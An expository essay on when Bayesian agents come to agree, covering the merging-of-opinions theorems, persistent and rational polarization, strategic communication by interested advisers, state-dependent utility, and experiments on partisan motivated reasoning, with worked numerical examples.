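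In *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, Miller and Sanchirico (1996) prove the theorem by imagining that the agents bet against each other. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin's probability of heads is 0.5, and Ben is certain that it is 0.6. Ann agrees to pay Ben $9 for every head, and Ben agrees to pay Ann $11 for every tail. Ann expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = $1 per toss, and Ben expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = $1 per toss. By the law of large numbers, each is certain of winning $1 per toss on average in the long run. But one's gain is the other's loss, so each is certain of an outcome that the other thinks impossible. Miller and Sanchirico show how to build a similar series of bets from any disagreement that keeps recurring and stays above some fixed size. Agents who meet the absolute continuity condition therefore can't expect to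 go on disagreeing in this way.

Blackwell and Dubins's proof tracks the ratio of the first agent's probability for the record so far to the second agent's. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Merging of Opinions* sets out the steps. The second agent always expects the ratio to stay the same, on average, after the next observation. A quantity that has this property and can't fall below zero must eventually settle down. Absolute continuity then ensures that the first agent expects it to settle at a positive number. With the two priors in the table, it settles at about 3 in favour of the person who started with Beta(1, 1) if the long-run share of heads is 0.6. New observations would keep moving the ratio if the agents still disagreed substantially about what comes next, so a settled ratio means that their forecasts nearly agree.

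The theorem gives no rate of convergence. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic with the prior Beta(1, 8), who expects heads about 11% of the time, and an optimist with the prior Beta(8, 1), who expects heads about 89% of the time. After 600 tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.65, their estimates for the next toss differ by only about 0.01, but the total variation distance is still 0.23. In this model, the difference between their estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* and the total variation distance in proportion to 1/√*n*. In 80 further simulations with biases drawn from the sceptic's prior, the average total variation distance was 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. It was largest for coins that almost never landed heads, because the optimist had thought such coins extremely unlikely.

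The agents are "certain" to merge only in the sense that they themselves give merging probability 1. The philosopher Clark Glymour made a similar complaint about theorems on convergence to the truth, which show only that rational Bayesians are sure they will find it. According to *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, one argument against Bayesians judges the size of the set of cases in which they fail by a topological standard instead of by their own probabilities. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not provide a guarantee that is independent of the agents' priors. For ordinary coins, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem does, since it implies that the sceptic and the optimist will merge for any fixed bias strictly between 0 and 1.

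### What one agent rules out

Ann's and Ben's opinions will never merge. Each is certain of a different bias, so no record of tosses changes either one's mind, and the total variation distance between them stays at 1, as it would even if Ben's figure were 0.5001. Neither rules out any finite series of heads and tails, but each rules out the other's long-run frequency, which they would need infinitely many tosses to observe.

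This makes absolute continuity a much stronger condition than it looks. If there are only finitely many possibilities, an agent can satisfy it by giving each one positive probability, which seems to require only an open mind. But a coin tossed forever can produce uncountably many sequences, and no prior can give them all positive probability. Ann's prior treats all sequences of a given length as equally likely. Over ten tosses, no prior could be more open-minded, but over an infinite series it makes her certain that the proportion of heads will approach one half.

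Miller and Sanchirico describe the possible sequences as a branching tree, with a probability of heads at each fork. If someone filled in two such trees at random, there would be no reason for the probabilities far along a branch to match. In a later paper, *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997), they confirmed this for a very broad definition of drawing priors at random. Two agents with such priors have no chance of coming to agree even about the next observation. Almost surely, each is certain of something the other thinks impossible.

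The result is good evidence that Bayes' rule doesn't produce agreement by itself. It is weaker evidence about actual people, whose priors aren't drawn at random. In a randomly filled tree, an agent may learn nothing about later forks from earlier ones, whereas people usually expect the future to resemble the past in some way. If two people agree that the order of the tosses doesn't matter, and neither excludes any range of biases, they are close to meeting the condition. Miller and Sanchirico accept that absolute continuity is reasonable when agents restrict themselves to independent observations from a model with finitely many parameters. But they argue that this restriction is a substantive belief, which researchers should defend with evidence about how people think.

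Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that reason could not require absolute continuity, because nobody can say which prior everyone else's should be absolutely continuous with respect to. When there are uncountably many possibilities, no prior can play this role for all the others. The philosopher John Earman considered the idea that agreeing on what has zero probability is part of what makes a group of people a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart answer that scientific communities would then meet the condition by definition, and the interesting question would be whether any actual group of researchers is such a community.

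### Consensus or polarization

Absolute continuity can also hold in part. Suppose Clara gives probability 0.5 to a coin being exactly fair and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over all possible biases. David spreads all of his probability evenly over the same biases. An even spread gives any single bias probability zero, so David gives zero probability to the coin being exactly fair.

After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, Clara's probability that the coin is exactly fair is about 0.96, and David's is still zero. If the coin is fair, her probability will approach 1, and so will the total variation distance between their distributions. If it isn't, she will eventually give up that hypothesis and their distributions will merge.

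Nielsen and Stewart prove that every case has this structure. Any agent's prior has two parts relative to another agent's prior. One part, with weight δ, is absolutely continuous with respect to the other prior, and the other part, with weight 1 − δ, is certain of something to which the other agent gives probability zero. In Clara's case, δ is 0.5. The first agent must then give probability δ to merging with the other agent and 1 − δ to polarizing, meaning that the total variation distance between them approaches 1. The first agent can't coherently give any probability to a middle outcome, such as a distance that settles at 0.6. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem is the case in which δ is 1.

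The result requires that the second agent allow for every finite piece of evidence the first might receive, and that the evidence would eventually settle every question the agents have opinions about. Under these conditions, an agent is certain of merging if and only if absolute continuity holds.

Polarization in this sense may be less serious than it sounds. If the coin is fair, Clara and David both end up expecting heads on half of the tosses, and their forecasts for the next toss or the next hundred converge. They disagree completely only about whether the bias is exactly 0.5. This kind of disagreement might matter a great deal to a physicist asking whether a constant is exactly zero, but it would make almost no difference to someone betting on the next few tosses.

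Agents' beliefs can also diverge over short periods for reasons unrelated to zero probabilities. Nielsen and Stewart give the example of two polling experts before an election in which candidates 1 and 2 belong to one party and candidates 3 and 4 to the other.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | First party wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert, before the primaries | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
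| Second expert, before the primaries | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 7/12 |
| First expert, after 1 and 3 win them | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Second expert, after 1 and 3 win them | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Both experts learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their primaries. The first expert thinks the first party has chosen its weaker candidate, and the second thinks it has chosen its stronger one. The first expert's probability that this party will win falls from 0.42 to 0.33, while the second's rises from 0.58 to 0.67. Two agents' probabilities move further apart in this way whenever the evidence has a Bayes factor below 1 for the less confident agent and above 1 for the more confident one.

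Evidence can even create disagreement. Suppose one person gives a claim a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.9. Someone is about to toss a fair coin that has nothing to do with the claim. Because neither person knows how the coin will land, both give a probability of 0.5 to the statement that either the claim is true and the coin lands heads, or the claim is false and it lands tails. If they then see heads, the statement is true only if the claim is, so their probabilities for it become 0.1 and 0.9.

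Subjective Bayesians can accept all of these cases, since they promise agreement only after enough evidence. The philosopher Simon Huttegger, whom Nielsen and Stewart quote, regards differing opinions as "just a sign that not enough evidence has accumulated yet". This is a fair reply in the case of the two polling experts, whose disagreement will end on election day. But it means that subjective Bayesians can't treat a present disagreement as a sign that someone is irrational.

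### Agreeing on every prediction

A more serious problem arises when no amount of the available kind of evidence would settle the question. Suppose two agents want to know whether A or B is true, and their only evidence is a series of independent reports from one source. The first agent thinks the source is right 60% of the time, and the second thinks it is right 40% of the time. The source reports "A" in 60% of cases.

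The first agent believes the source is right 60% of the time, so it expects a report of "A" in 60% of cases if A is true and in 40% if B is true. The second agent believes the source is wrong 60% of the time, so it expects the reverse. Each report of "A" therefore multiplies the first agent's odds on A by 1.5 and divides the second agent's by 1.5. If both start at even odds and see 60 reports of "A" and 40 of "B", the first agent concludes that A is true, at odds of over 3,000 to 1, and the second concludes that B is true, at the same odds.

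The Blackwell–Dubins theorem holds here. Both agents are almost sure that the next report has a 60% chance of being "A", and their forecasts of all later reports merge as well, but they are nearly certain of opposite answers.

These agents are dogmatic about the source, but a little doubt would not be enough to make them agree. Suppose the first agent assigns probability 0.9 to the source being right 60% of the time and 0.1 to it being right 40% of the time, and the second agent reverses these numbers. Both start at 0.5 for A. After unlimited reports, they would know that the source reports "A" 60% of the time. This could mean either that A is true and the source is right 60% of the time, or that B is true and the source is right 40% of the time. The first agent ends at 0.9 for A and the second at 0.1, and further reports would not change these probabilities. The question is not identified,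 meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not single out one answer.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, studied what happens when agents are almost, but not completely, sure how to interpret their evidence. In the simplest version of their model, two agents have priors about whether A or B is true and see the same endless series of signals, *a* or *b*. Each agent also has a probability density over how often *a* would occur if A were true, *f*_A, and another for how often it would occur if B were true, *f*_B. Neither agent completely rules out any frequency. Once they have learned the actual long-run frequency of *a*, written ρ, each agent's odds on A are

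final odds = [*f*_A(ρ) / *f*_B(ρ)] × prior odds

Both agents learn ρ, but they may have different densities and different priors, so their final odds will almost always differ.

They give a practical reason for not ruling out any frequency. Traces of radioactive material at three sites would be strong evidence that a country had a secret weapons programme. But if inspectors found traces in every building in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments. In the usual models, where agents are certain what each signal means, more traces could only make the agents more confident that the country had a weapons programme.

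### How much harm a small doubt does

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that agents who are nearly sure how to read the signals do not always end up nearly in agreement. As an agent's doubts about the signals shrink, the agent becomes almost certain of learning the truth. But for every model in which agents are certain how to read the signals, there is a way to add arbitrarily small doubts that makes both agents almost certain they will end up far apart.

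Suppose the first agent expects the source to be right 75% of the time and the second expects 76%, each to within a quarter of a percentage point. Each also leaves a 1% chance that the source's accuracy could be anything. The first agent's prior for A is 2/3 and the second's is 1/3. If A is true and the source reports "A" exactly 75% of the time, the first agent becomes almost certain of A. The second agent expected "A" in about 76% of reports if A were true and about 24% if B were. Since 75% fits neither, she decides that the source's accuracy could have been anything. Its reports are then no evidence about A, so her probability for A returns to 1/3. Each agent can foresee this, so each is about 99% sure of learning the truth and about 99% sure that the other will not.

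This disagreement would take a very long time to appear. With a few dozen reports, 75% and 76% are impossible to tell apart, so both agents would become confident of A. The second agent would need tens of thousands of reports to conclude that something was wrong with her view of the source. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that cases like this have a middle period in which the agents' beliefs are close, and that it can last as long as one likes if the doubts are small enough. The period can also be short, as in one of their numerical examples, where the doubts are only about one in a thousand but the expected disagreement starts to grow quickly after about 30 signals.

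Expecting to disagree later can change what people do now. Suppose the second agent owns an asset that will pay $1 if A is true, and the first agent can name a price. If he buys it immediately for 1/3 of a dollar, which is what she thinks it is worth, he expects to gain 1/3 of a dollar. If he waits, he expects a 2/3 chance of learning that A is true while she still values the asset at 1/3, so his expected gain is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. He therefore waits, but he would have bought it immediately if he had expected them both to learn the truth.

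Small doubts do little harm if each agent would treat the frequency the other expects as overwhelming evidence for the same answer. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this for doubts that shrink in a sufficiently regular way, and show that whether the condition holds often depends on how the agents regard large surprises. Suppose the first agent expects the source to be right 80% of the time, the second expects 60%, and the source reports "A" in 80% of cases. The second agent's expectation was wrong by 20 percentage points if A is true and by 40 if B is true.

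If her doubts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), an error of 40 points is far less likely than one of 20, and the ratio grows without limit as her doubts shrink. She therefore becomes almost certain of A, as the first agent does. If her doubts instead follow a distribution with fatter tails, such as a Pareto distribution in which an error twice as large is still a quarter as likely, she moves from even odds to only 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8, however small her doubts are. In both cases, the disagreement disappears as the two agents' expected accuracies converge.

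Fat tails can arise from ordinary uncertainty. Someone whose errors follow a bell curve, but who isn't sure how wide the curve is, should use a distribution with fat tails. The agents most likely to reach agreement are therefore those who are confident about how large their errors could be, and it isn't clear that real people are justified in that confidence.

A subjective Bayesian's best reply is that people can usually look for a different kind of evidence. The two agents who disagree about whether a source is right 60% or 40% of the time could ask it a hundred questions whose answers they already know. If it gets about 60 right, and both accept that it is as accurate on the new question as on the old ones, they will soon agree that A is true. The disagreement lasts only if they can't check the source or disagree about whether the check is relevant.

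For some questions, such a check is hard to find. Two observers of a workforce could come to agree on how many workers will volunteer for overtime each month, but one might still think the volunteers want the money and the other that they are afraid of their manager. More overtime records won't settle this if both explanations predict the same records, so the observers would have to find a situation in which the two motives would lead workers to behave differently.

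## Whether different values get in the way of agreement on facts

Bayes' rule has no term for what an agent wants, so two agents with the same prior who read the same evidence in the same way must reach the same posterior, however much their utilities differ. If both negotiators in the wage dispute had started at 0.5, the first auditor's report would have moved both to 0.8. Taylor and Bosworth (2020) point out in *Agreeing to Disagree Politically* that people who agree on the facts can still disagree over policy, for instance when one is a manufacturer who gains from protectionism and the other is a consumer who loses from it.

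An agent who becomes more confident of something because she hopes it is true breaks Bayes' rule. Her values can still be evidence, though. For example, a manager who would hate to work nights has some reason to think her staff would too. But she can tell other people about her dislike, which then gives them evidence as well.

This is a strong case for the first claim in the 2018 forum discussion, that correct Bayesian thinkers should be able to converge on beliefs even if their values differ. But it assumes that the agents have the same evidence, or at least know each other's posteriors. Agents who want different things may mislead each other or investigate different questions. An observer may also misread what they believe, because people can make the same choice for different reasons.

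### Advice from someone with an interest

Suppose an arbitrator has to set a wage rise. The most the company can afford is between 0% and 15%, and the arbitrator thinks every figure in that range is equally likely. The union's economist has studied the accounts and knows the exact figure. The arbitrator wants to award exactly that figure. The economist wants an award 0.75 percentage points higher, and the arbitrator knows this. For each of them, the loss from an award is the square of its distance from the award they want, so missing by 2 points is four times as bad as missing by 1.

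If the arbitrator believed whatever the economist said, she would add 0.75 to the true figure. If he subtracted 0.75 to correct for this, she would add 1.5 instead, and his estimate would still be 0.75 too high.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information the economist can still convey. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk because the messages cost nothing to send and the listener can't check them. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the economist divides the range of possible figures into intervals and reveals only which one contains the true figure.

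A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains how to find the intervals. When told which interval the figure is in, the arbitrator awards its midpoint. If the true figure is exactly at the boundary between two intervals, the economist must be indifferent between the two awards, so the award she wants, which is 0.75 above the boundary, must be halfway between them. Each interval must therefore be 4 × 0.75 = 3 points longer than the one below it. Intervals of 2, 5 and 8 points fit the range exactly.

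| Economist's message | What the company can afford | Arbitrator's award |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0% to 2% | 1% |
| Middle | 2% to 7% | 4.5% |
| High | 7% to 15% | 11% |

If the true figure is 7%, the economist wants 7.75%, which is halfway between 4.5% and 11%. If it is 6%, she wants 6.75%. Saying "high" would then get her 11%, which is further from 6.75% than 4.5% is, so she has no reason to exaggerate.

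On a scale from 0 to 1, her bias is 1/20 and the boundaries are at 2/15 and 7/15. A fourth interval is impossible because the second, third and fourth would have to be 3, 6 and 9 points longer than the first, which adds up to 18 points in a range of only 15. In general, *k* intervals are possible only if the bias is less than 1/(2*k*(*k* − 1)) of the range, so it must be below 1/4 for two intervals and below 1/12 for three. An economist who wanted 3.75 points more than the company could afford, which is 1/4 of the range, could not tell the arbitrator anything.

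The two therefore end up with different beliefs, although they had the same prior and are both rational. If the company can afford 7.5%, the economist is certain of this, while the arbitrator thinks all figures from 7% to 15% are equally likely. Aumann's theorem does not apply because the arbitrator never learns the economist's posterior.

The economist does not gain from this. In the example, the award of 11% is above the 8.25% she wanted. Over all the possible figures, the squared gap between the award and the one she wants averages about 4.1. It would average about 0.6 if she could commit in advance to telling the truth. The arbitrator would gain too, since his average squared gap would fall from 3.6 with the three messages to zero. But if nobody can enforce her promise to be honest, she would have a reason to break it once she has seen the figure.

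Her most precise message is "low", the one least favourable to her side. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture slides, covers the opposite case, where the sender wants a lower action than the receiver does and the shortest interval is at the top. If a company economist wanted an award 0.75 points below the true figure, the boundaries between his messages would be at 8% and 13%. If he admitted that the company could afford more than 13%, that would be very informative.

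Communication can also fail completely. If the arbitrator ignores everything the economist says, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if she chooses them carelessly, he has no reason to listen. This "babbling" equilibrium exists however close their interests are. Sobel and Crawford show, under some further assumptions, that before the economist learns the facts, both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, and that the arbitrator does better as their preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that equilibria with intervals exist and gave a correct one.

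### Evidence and penalties

The economist could avoid the problem by showing the arbitrator the accounts. If she can withhold them but not forge them, the arbitrator can announce that he will treat silence as proof that the company can afford nothing. She will then show him the accounts whatever the figure is, because an award equal to the true figure is always closer to what she wants than an award of zero.

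Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when decision-makers can rely on verifiable information of this kind. They found that a decision-maker who reasons strategically and knows which variables are relevant and what the parties want may learn everything relevant even without competition between the parties. For someone who lacks this sophistication or knowledge, competition is not generally enough, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. An inexperienced arbitrator might therefore benefit from hearing both the union and the company, because each has a reason to produce the documents that the other would leave out. Even an experienced arbitrator needs to know that the economist has the accounts, because she could otherwise be silent simply because she never received them.

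*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies senders who can lie but are penalized for it, a case between talk that no one can check and evidence that no one can fake. In the wage example, suppose that an audit next year will establish what the company could afford, and that the economist will then lose three times the square of her misstatement. If she is free to name any figure, there is an equilibrium in which she always overstates by 0.25 points. The arbitrator knows the size of the exaggeration, so he subtracts 0.25 and awards the correct amount. He learns the truth even though all her statements are false. She has no reason to overstate by more, because the extra penalty would outweigh the gain from a higher award.

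Penalties and evidence work only if the listener trusts them. Taylor and Bosworth point out that agreement requires each person to believe the other is honest as well as rational, and they suggest that declining trust helps explain political polarization in the United States. An honest economist who can't prove her figures may be no more able to persuade a suspicious arbitrator than a biased economist would be.

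### Investigating only what matters

People also have different evidence because they look into different things. Taylor and Bosworth note that some questions matter so little to a person that it would be irrational to spend any effort trying to answer them correctly. A union negotiator may spend weeks studying a company's accounts, while a shareholder who has already decided to sell won't open them. They may then disagree about whether the company can afford a pay rise, but only because the negotiator knows more.

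If the same person investigates and advises, her values can affect how much she finds out. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015), a sender has to pay for information before she gives advice, and in every equilibrium she passes on everything she has learned. Intuitively, she wouldn't pay for details she wasn't going to use. If the union's economist expects to tell the arbitrator only "low", "middle" or "high", and a rough study of the accounts is cheaper than a thorough one, she will learn only which of the three is true. She and the arbitrator then have the same beliefs, but neither knows the exact figure.

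A more lasting disagreement can arise when people learn about an option only by choosing it. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild compared this to playing a slot machine with two arms whose payouts the player doesn't know, which is why theorists call these bandit problems. A shop, for example, finds out how customers respond to a price only by charging it. Rothschild showed that a shop that experiments optimally may still settle permanently on the wrong price, and that two identical shops may settle on different prices. In 1988 David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer analysed a more general class of problems in which an agent can stop learning before it knows the truth. This happens when the action that looks best given the agent's beliefs produces no evidence that would change them.

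Different values can lead to the same result. Suppose Maya and Tom manage similar firms, and each can choose a five-day or a four-day week every month. Both assign probability 0.5 to the hypothesis that a four-day week suits firms like theirs. A four-day month goes well with probability 0.6 if the hypothesis is true and 0.4 if it is false. They differ only in how much they like five-day weeks. To Maya, a month of five-day weeks is as good as a 45% chance of a four-day month that goes well. Tom cares more about his workers' free time, so to him it is only as good as a 30% chance.

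Each bad month multiplies the odds that the four-day week is suitable by 2/3, and each good month multiplies them by 3/2. If Maya considers only the month ahead, she gives up as soon as she has had three more bad months than good ones. Her probability that the four-day week is suitable is then about 0.23, and the chance that the next four-day month would go well is slightly under 45%. She never changes her mind again, because she learns nothing about four-day months from five-day ones. If the four-day week does suit firms like hers, she will abandon it at some point with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%.

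Tom never gives up, because even in the worst case a good month has a 40% chance and he needs only 30%. He will eventually be almost certain of the truth. Maya can therefore stay at 0.23 indefinitely while Tom stays near 1, though they had the same prior and neither misread any evidence. If Maya took later months into account, she would experiment for longer, because what she learned could help her in those months. But if she gave the distant future less weight than the present, a long enough run of bad months would still make her stop.

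Maya and Tom can end this disagreement by pooling their data. Maya interprets each month of Tom's results as she would her own, so if she sees his records she will come to agree with him. Pooling would help even if every manager had Maya's values. If a hundred of them tried the four-day week in the same month and shared their results each month, the probability that they would all abandon a suitable four-day week would be only about 1%. But each would have some reason to let the others do the experimenting. And if Tom wants other firms to adopt shorter hours, his account of his results is open to the same doubts as the economist's advice, unless he can show the records.

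### Reading beliefs off choices

An arbitrator who can't trust what people say might instead look at what they do. Suppose Nina is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and a ticket that pays $2 if it stays dry. If a dollar is worth the same to her in either case, she must think the probability of rain is 2/3. But if a dollar is worth twice as much to her when it rains, perhaps because she has to take taxis, she thinks the probability is only 1/2.

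No other bet on the rain would show which description is right. Take a ticket that pays *x* dollars if it rains and *y* dollars if it doesn't. Its expected utility is

- 0.5 × 2*x* + 0.5 × *y* = *x* + *y*/2 if Nina's probability is 0.5 and money is worth double in the rain;
- (2/3)*x* + (1/3)*y* = (2/3)(*x* + *y*/2) if her probability is 2/3 and money is always worth the same.

The second number is always two-thirds of the first, so both descriptions rank every ticket the same way. Even a 0.9 probability of rain fits Nina's choices if a dollar is worth only 2/9 as much to her in the rain as in dry weather. Theorists call utility state-dependent when the value of a prize depends on which state of the world occurs.

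Savage's theory arrives at a single probability by treating some prizes as equally good in every state, so the probability depends on which prizes those are. Suppose that Nina would take a taxi whatever the weather, and that a ride costs $10 when it is dry and $20 when it rains. Two observers see the same set of her choices. One assumes that money has a constant value to her and infers that her probability of rain is 2/3. The other assumes that a taxi ride has a constant value and infers 0.8, because a free ride saves her twice as many dollars in the rain.

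In the wage dispute, a union negotiator might buy insurance that pays out if the company fails. He may think failure is likely, or he may share the company's own estimate but expect to need money far more if he and his members lose their jobs. An observer who overlooked the second possibility could mistake that need for a disagreement about the facts. An observer could also see agreement where there is none, since two people with different beliefs can make the same bets. Agents with state-dependent utility can still agree on the facts, but others may be unable to tell whether they do.

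Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, show that this mistake can hurt an employer who designs an incentive contract. If the employer uses the wrong probabilities and utilities for an employee, even ones that follow from the standard theory, the contract may induce the employee to do something that is not in the employer's interest.

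Changes in people's bets are more informative than the bets themselves. Suppose Nina hears a forecast that is four times as likely before rain as before dry weather. If her probability of rain was 0.5 and money is worth twice as much to her in the rain, her odds on rain rise from 1 to 4 and her betting odds rise from 2 to 8. If her probability was 2/3 and money is worth the same to her in either weather, both rise from 2 to 8. Her bets are the same in both cases, so an observer can't tell from them which description is right. But if he knows that the value of money to her hasn't changed, he can infer from the rise in her betting odds that she received evidence with a Bayes factor of 4. He can then use that evidence himself without knowing what she believed at the start.

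Choices that influence the event can separate belief from value, as the economist Jacques Drèze proposed. Nina can't affect the weather, but the union's negotiator could make the company more likely to survive by accepting more flexible shifts. How much he would give up to raise the probability of survival by ten points depends on how much better off he would be if the company survived, not on how likely he already thinks survival is. By varying his stakes and watching how hard he tries, an observer could learn how much money is worth to him if the company survives and if it fails, and then infer from his bets how likely he thinks survival is. The observer would still need to know how much difference the negotiator thinks his efforts make.

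### Experiments on partisans

The agents in all these examples update correctly. Psychologists have asked whether people do too, or whether they engage in motivated reasoning, where wanting a conclusion to be true changes how they judge the evidence for it.

In the best-known experiment, Kahan, Peters, Dawson and colleagues (*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, 2017) gave 1,111 American adults a table of results and asked what it showed. In one version, the results came from a skin cream trial.

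| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

Only 75% of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't use it. The cream can seem to work at first glance because 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on crime in cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the correct answer in some versions was that the cream or the ban worked, and in others that it didn't.

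People who scored higher on a test of numeracy (skill with numbers) did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun problem, their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Highly numerate partisans were about 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited them than when it didn't. Among less numerate partisans, the difference was about 25 points. If this is right, the partisans who are best at interpreting data also disagree most about what the data show on political questions.

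Later studies cast doubt on the finding about numeracy. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) did not reproduce the larger effect among numerate people. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. Politics may still affect how people read data, even if skill with numbers doesn't make the effect worse.

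The design also leaves unclear whether participants were influenced by what they wanted or by what they already believed. Suppose a woman has read many studies which found that handgun bans reduce crime, but doesn't care which way the result comes out. If the obvious reading of the table is that the ban worked, she may accept it and move on. If the obvious reading is that the ban failed, she is surprised, checks the percentages and finds that the obvious reading was wrong. Her answers would look like those of someone who wanted bans to work. The more numerate she was, the more her checking would help.

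In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) tried to separate the influence of political identity from that of prior beliefs. In three studies, they measured people's prior beliefs about the facts and controlled for them statistically. Political identity still affected reasoning, but they found no evidence that this effect was larger among people who reasoned better. The effect of prior beliefs did increase fairly consistently with reasoning ability. The questions may not have fully measured prior beliefs, so some of the remaining effect of political identity could still be due to those beliefs.

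Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2024) uses an experiment that removes the influence of prior beliefs. About a thousand Americans answered factual questions on politically charged subjects. For each question, a participant gave a number that she thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. She then received a message saying whether the answer was above or below that number. The message came either from a source that always told the truth or from one that always reversed it, and she estimated the probability that the source was truthful.

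By her own account, "above" and "below" were equally likely to be true, so a truthful source and an untruthful one would each say "above" half the time. The message therefore has a Bayes factor of 1 and shouldn't change her estimate of the source's truthfulness. But people rated sources as more truthful when the message favoured their own party. If the participants reported their priors accurately, a difference in priors can't explain this, because each message was built around the participant's own prior. If people misreported their priors, perhaps to seem moderate, that could explain some of the effect. Even so, this is better evidence than the gun table that what people want affects what they believe.

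### Whether polarization shows irrationality

An experiment can show that partisans reason in a motivated way without showing that this is why they disagree. In *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal in the Study of Public Opinion* (2009), the political scientist John Bullock criticized the common assumption that unbiased people must move closer together as they learn the same things. The two polling experts, whose opinions moved apart after the same primaries, are one counterexample. Unbiased people's estimates of a quantity can also move apart.

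Suppose one voter is fairly sure that unemployment is 5%, while another thinks it is 6% but is very unsure. A report puts it at 9%. Both consider the report equally reliable, but the confident voter gives it a weight of 0.2 against her own estimate and the unsure voter gives it 0.8. The first moves to 5.8% and the second to 8.4%, so the gap between them grows from 1 point to 2.6. Neither is biased, but a researcher who saw only their estimates might think the first voter was resisting bad news about her party. With many more reports about the same month, the two would converge. If unemployment keeps changing, though, old reports become less useful, and the voters may never have enough current evidence to agree.

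Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that replies of this kind do not explain the hardest cases. Two Bayesians' opinions can move further apart, but neither can expect her own opinion to move in a particular direction. If she expected the evidence to make her more confident on average, she should already be more confident. Dorst calls this principle Reflection.

People often violate Reflection. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He had no opinion on whether philosophers are right to distinguish statements that are true by definition from those that are true because of how the world is. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction, and most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen could therefore predict which view he would hold if he went to Oxford, although choosing Oxford gave him no evidence about whether that view was correct.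 Dorst accepts that people's beliefs are predictable in this way but denies that this makes them irrational.

His explanation depends on ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence that a rational person can be unsure how to interpret. Suppose someone has to judge whether any word fits a string of letters with gaps, and she starts out 50% confident that one does. If she finds a word, she should be certain that one exists. If she doesn't, she can't tell whether there is no word or she has missed one, so she should stay fairly close to 50%.

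Suppose that half of the strings can be completed and that she finds a word for half of those. A quarter of the time, her confidence that the string can be completed rises to 100%. If it falls only to 47% the rest of the time, her average confidence after searching is 60%, and she could have predicted this rise from 50%. Searching still makes her more accurate, because her average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.18. But after many such strings, she will be confident that more than half can be completed, which is false. Someone whose task made it easier to recognize strings that can't be completed would come to believe that fewer than half can be.

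A Bayesian who knew her own success rate would avoid this. Only a third of the strings for which she found no word can be completed, so she should lower her confidence to 1/3 for those, and her average confidence would stay at 50%. Dorst answers that people often can't know their success rate, and that standard Bayesian models wrongly assume rational people are never unsure whether they have responded rationally. If he is right, people who examine opposing arguments more closely than supporting ones may reasonably expect this to make them more accurate. They become better at finding flaws on one side, so their opinions move predictably.

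His account fits political arguments better than it fits Thaler's experiment, in which the participants had no argument to examine and should not have moved at all. It can also be tested, because it implies that someone who had learned from feedback that she missed half of the words should stop drifting. If partisans who received the same kind of feedback about the flaws they had overlooked kept drifting towards their own side, ambiguity would be a poor explanation and motivated reasoning a better one.

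## Whether reasoning can bring values themselves together

Partisans who agreed on every fact might still want different things, unless reasoning can correct terminal values as well as beliefs.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) thought that reasoning could not bring values together. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes his claim that a desire lacks any "representative quality". Because a desire does not represent the world, as a belief does, no fact can show it to be false. On the Humean view, evidence changes what people want as a means to something else, but two people who know all the facts and whose desires are perfectly coherent can still have different terminal values.

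### What a shared fact settles

Ruth and Sam sit on a union committee that is deciding whether to ask for a four-day week, which would give each worker eight more free hours. If the shorter week reduced output, pay would fall by 20%; otherwise, it would stay the same. Both think these outcomes are equally likely. Ruth gives one point to each 1% of pay and half a point to each weekly hour of free time. Sam values pay as she does, but gives three points to each free hour.

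| Outcome | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Four-day week, output falls | −16 | 4 |
| Four-day week, output holds up | 4 | 24 |
| 5% pay rise | 5 | 5 |
| Three more free hours | 1.5 | 9 |

The four-day week has an expected utility of −6 for Ruth and 14 for Sam, so she opposes it and he supports it. After a trial shows that output holds up, both support it. Later the company offers a choice between a 5% pay rise and three more free hours. Ruth wants the money and Sam wants the time. Both know exactly what each offer would bring, so no further fact would settle their disagreement. The trial led them to agree about the four-day week, but they still value money and time differently.

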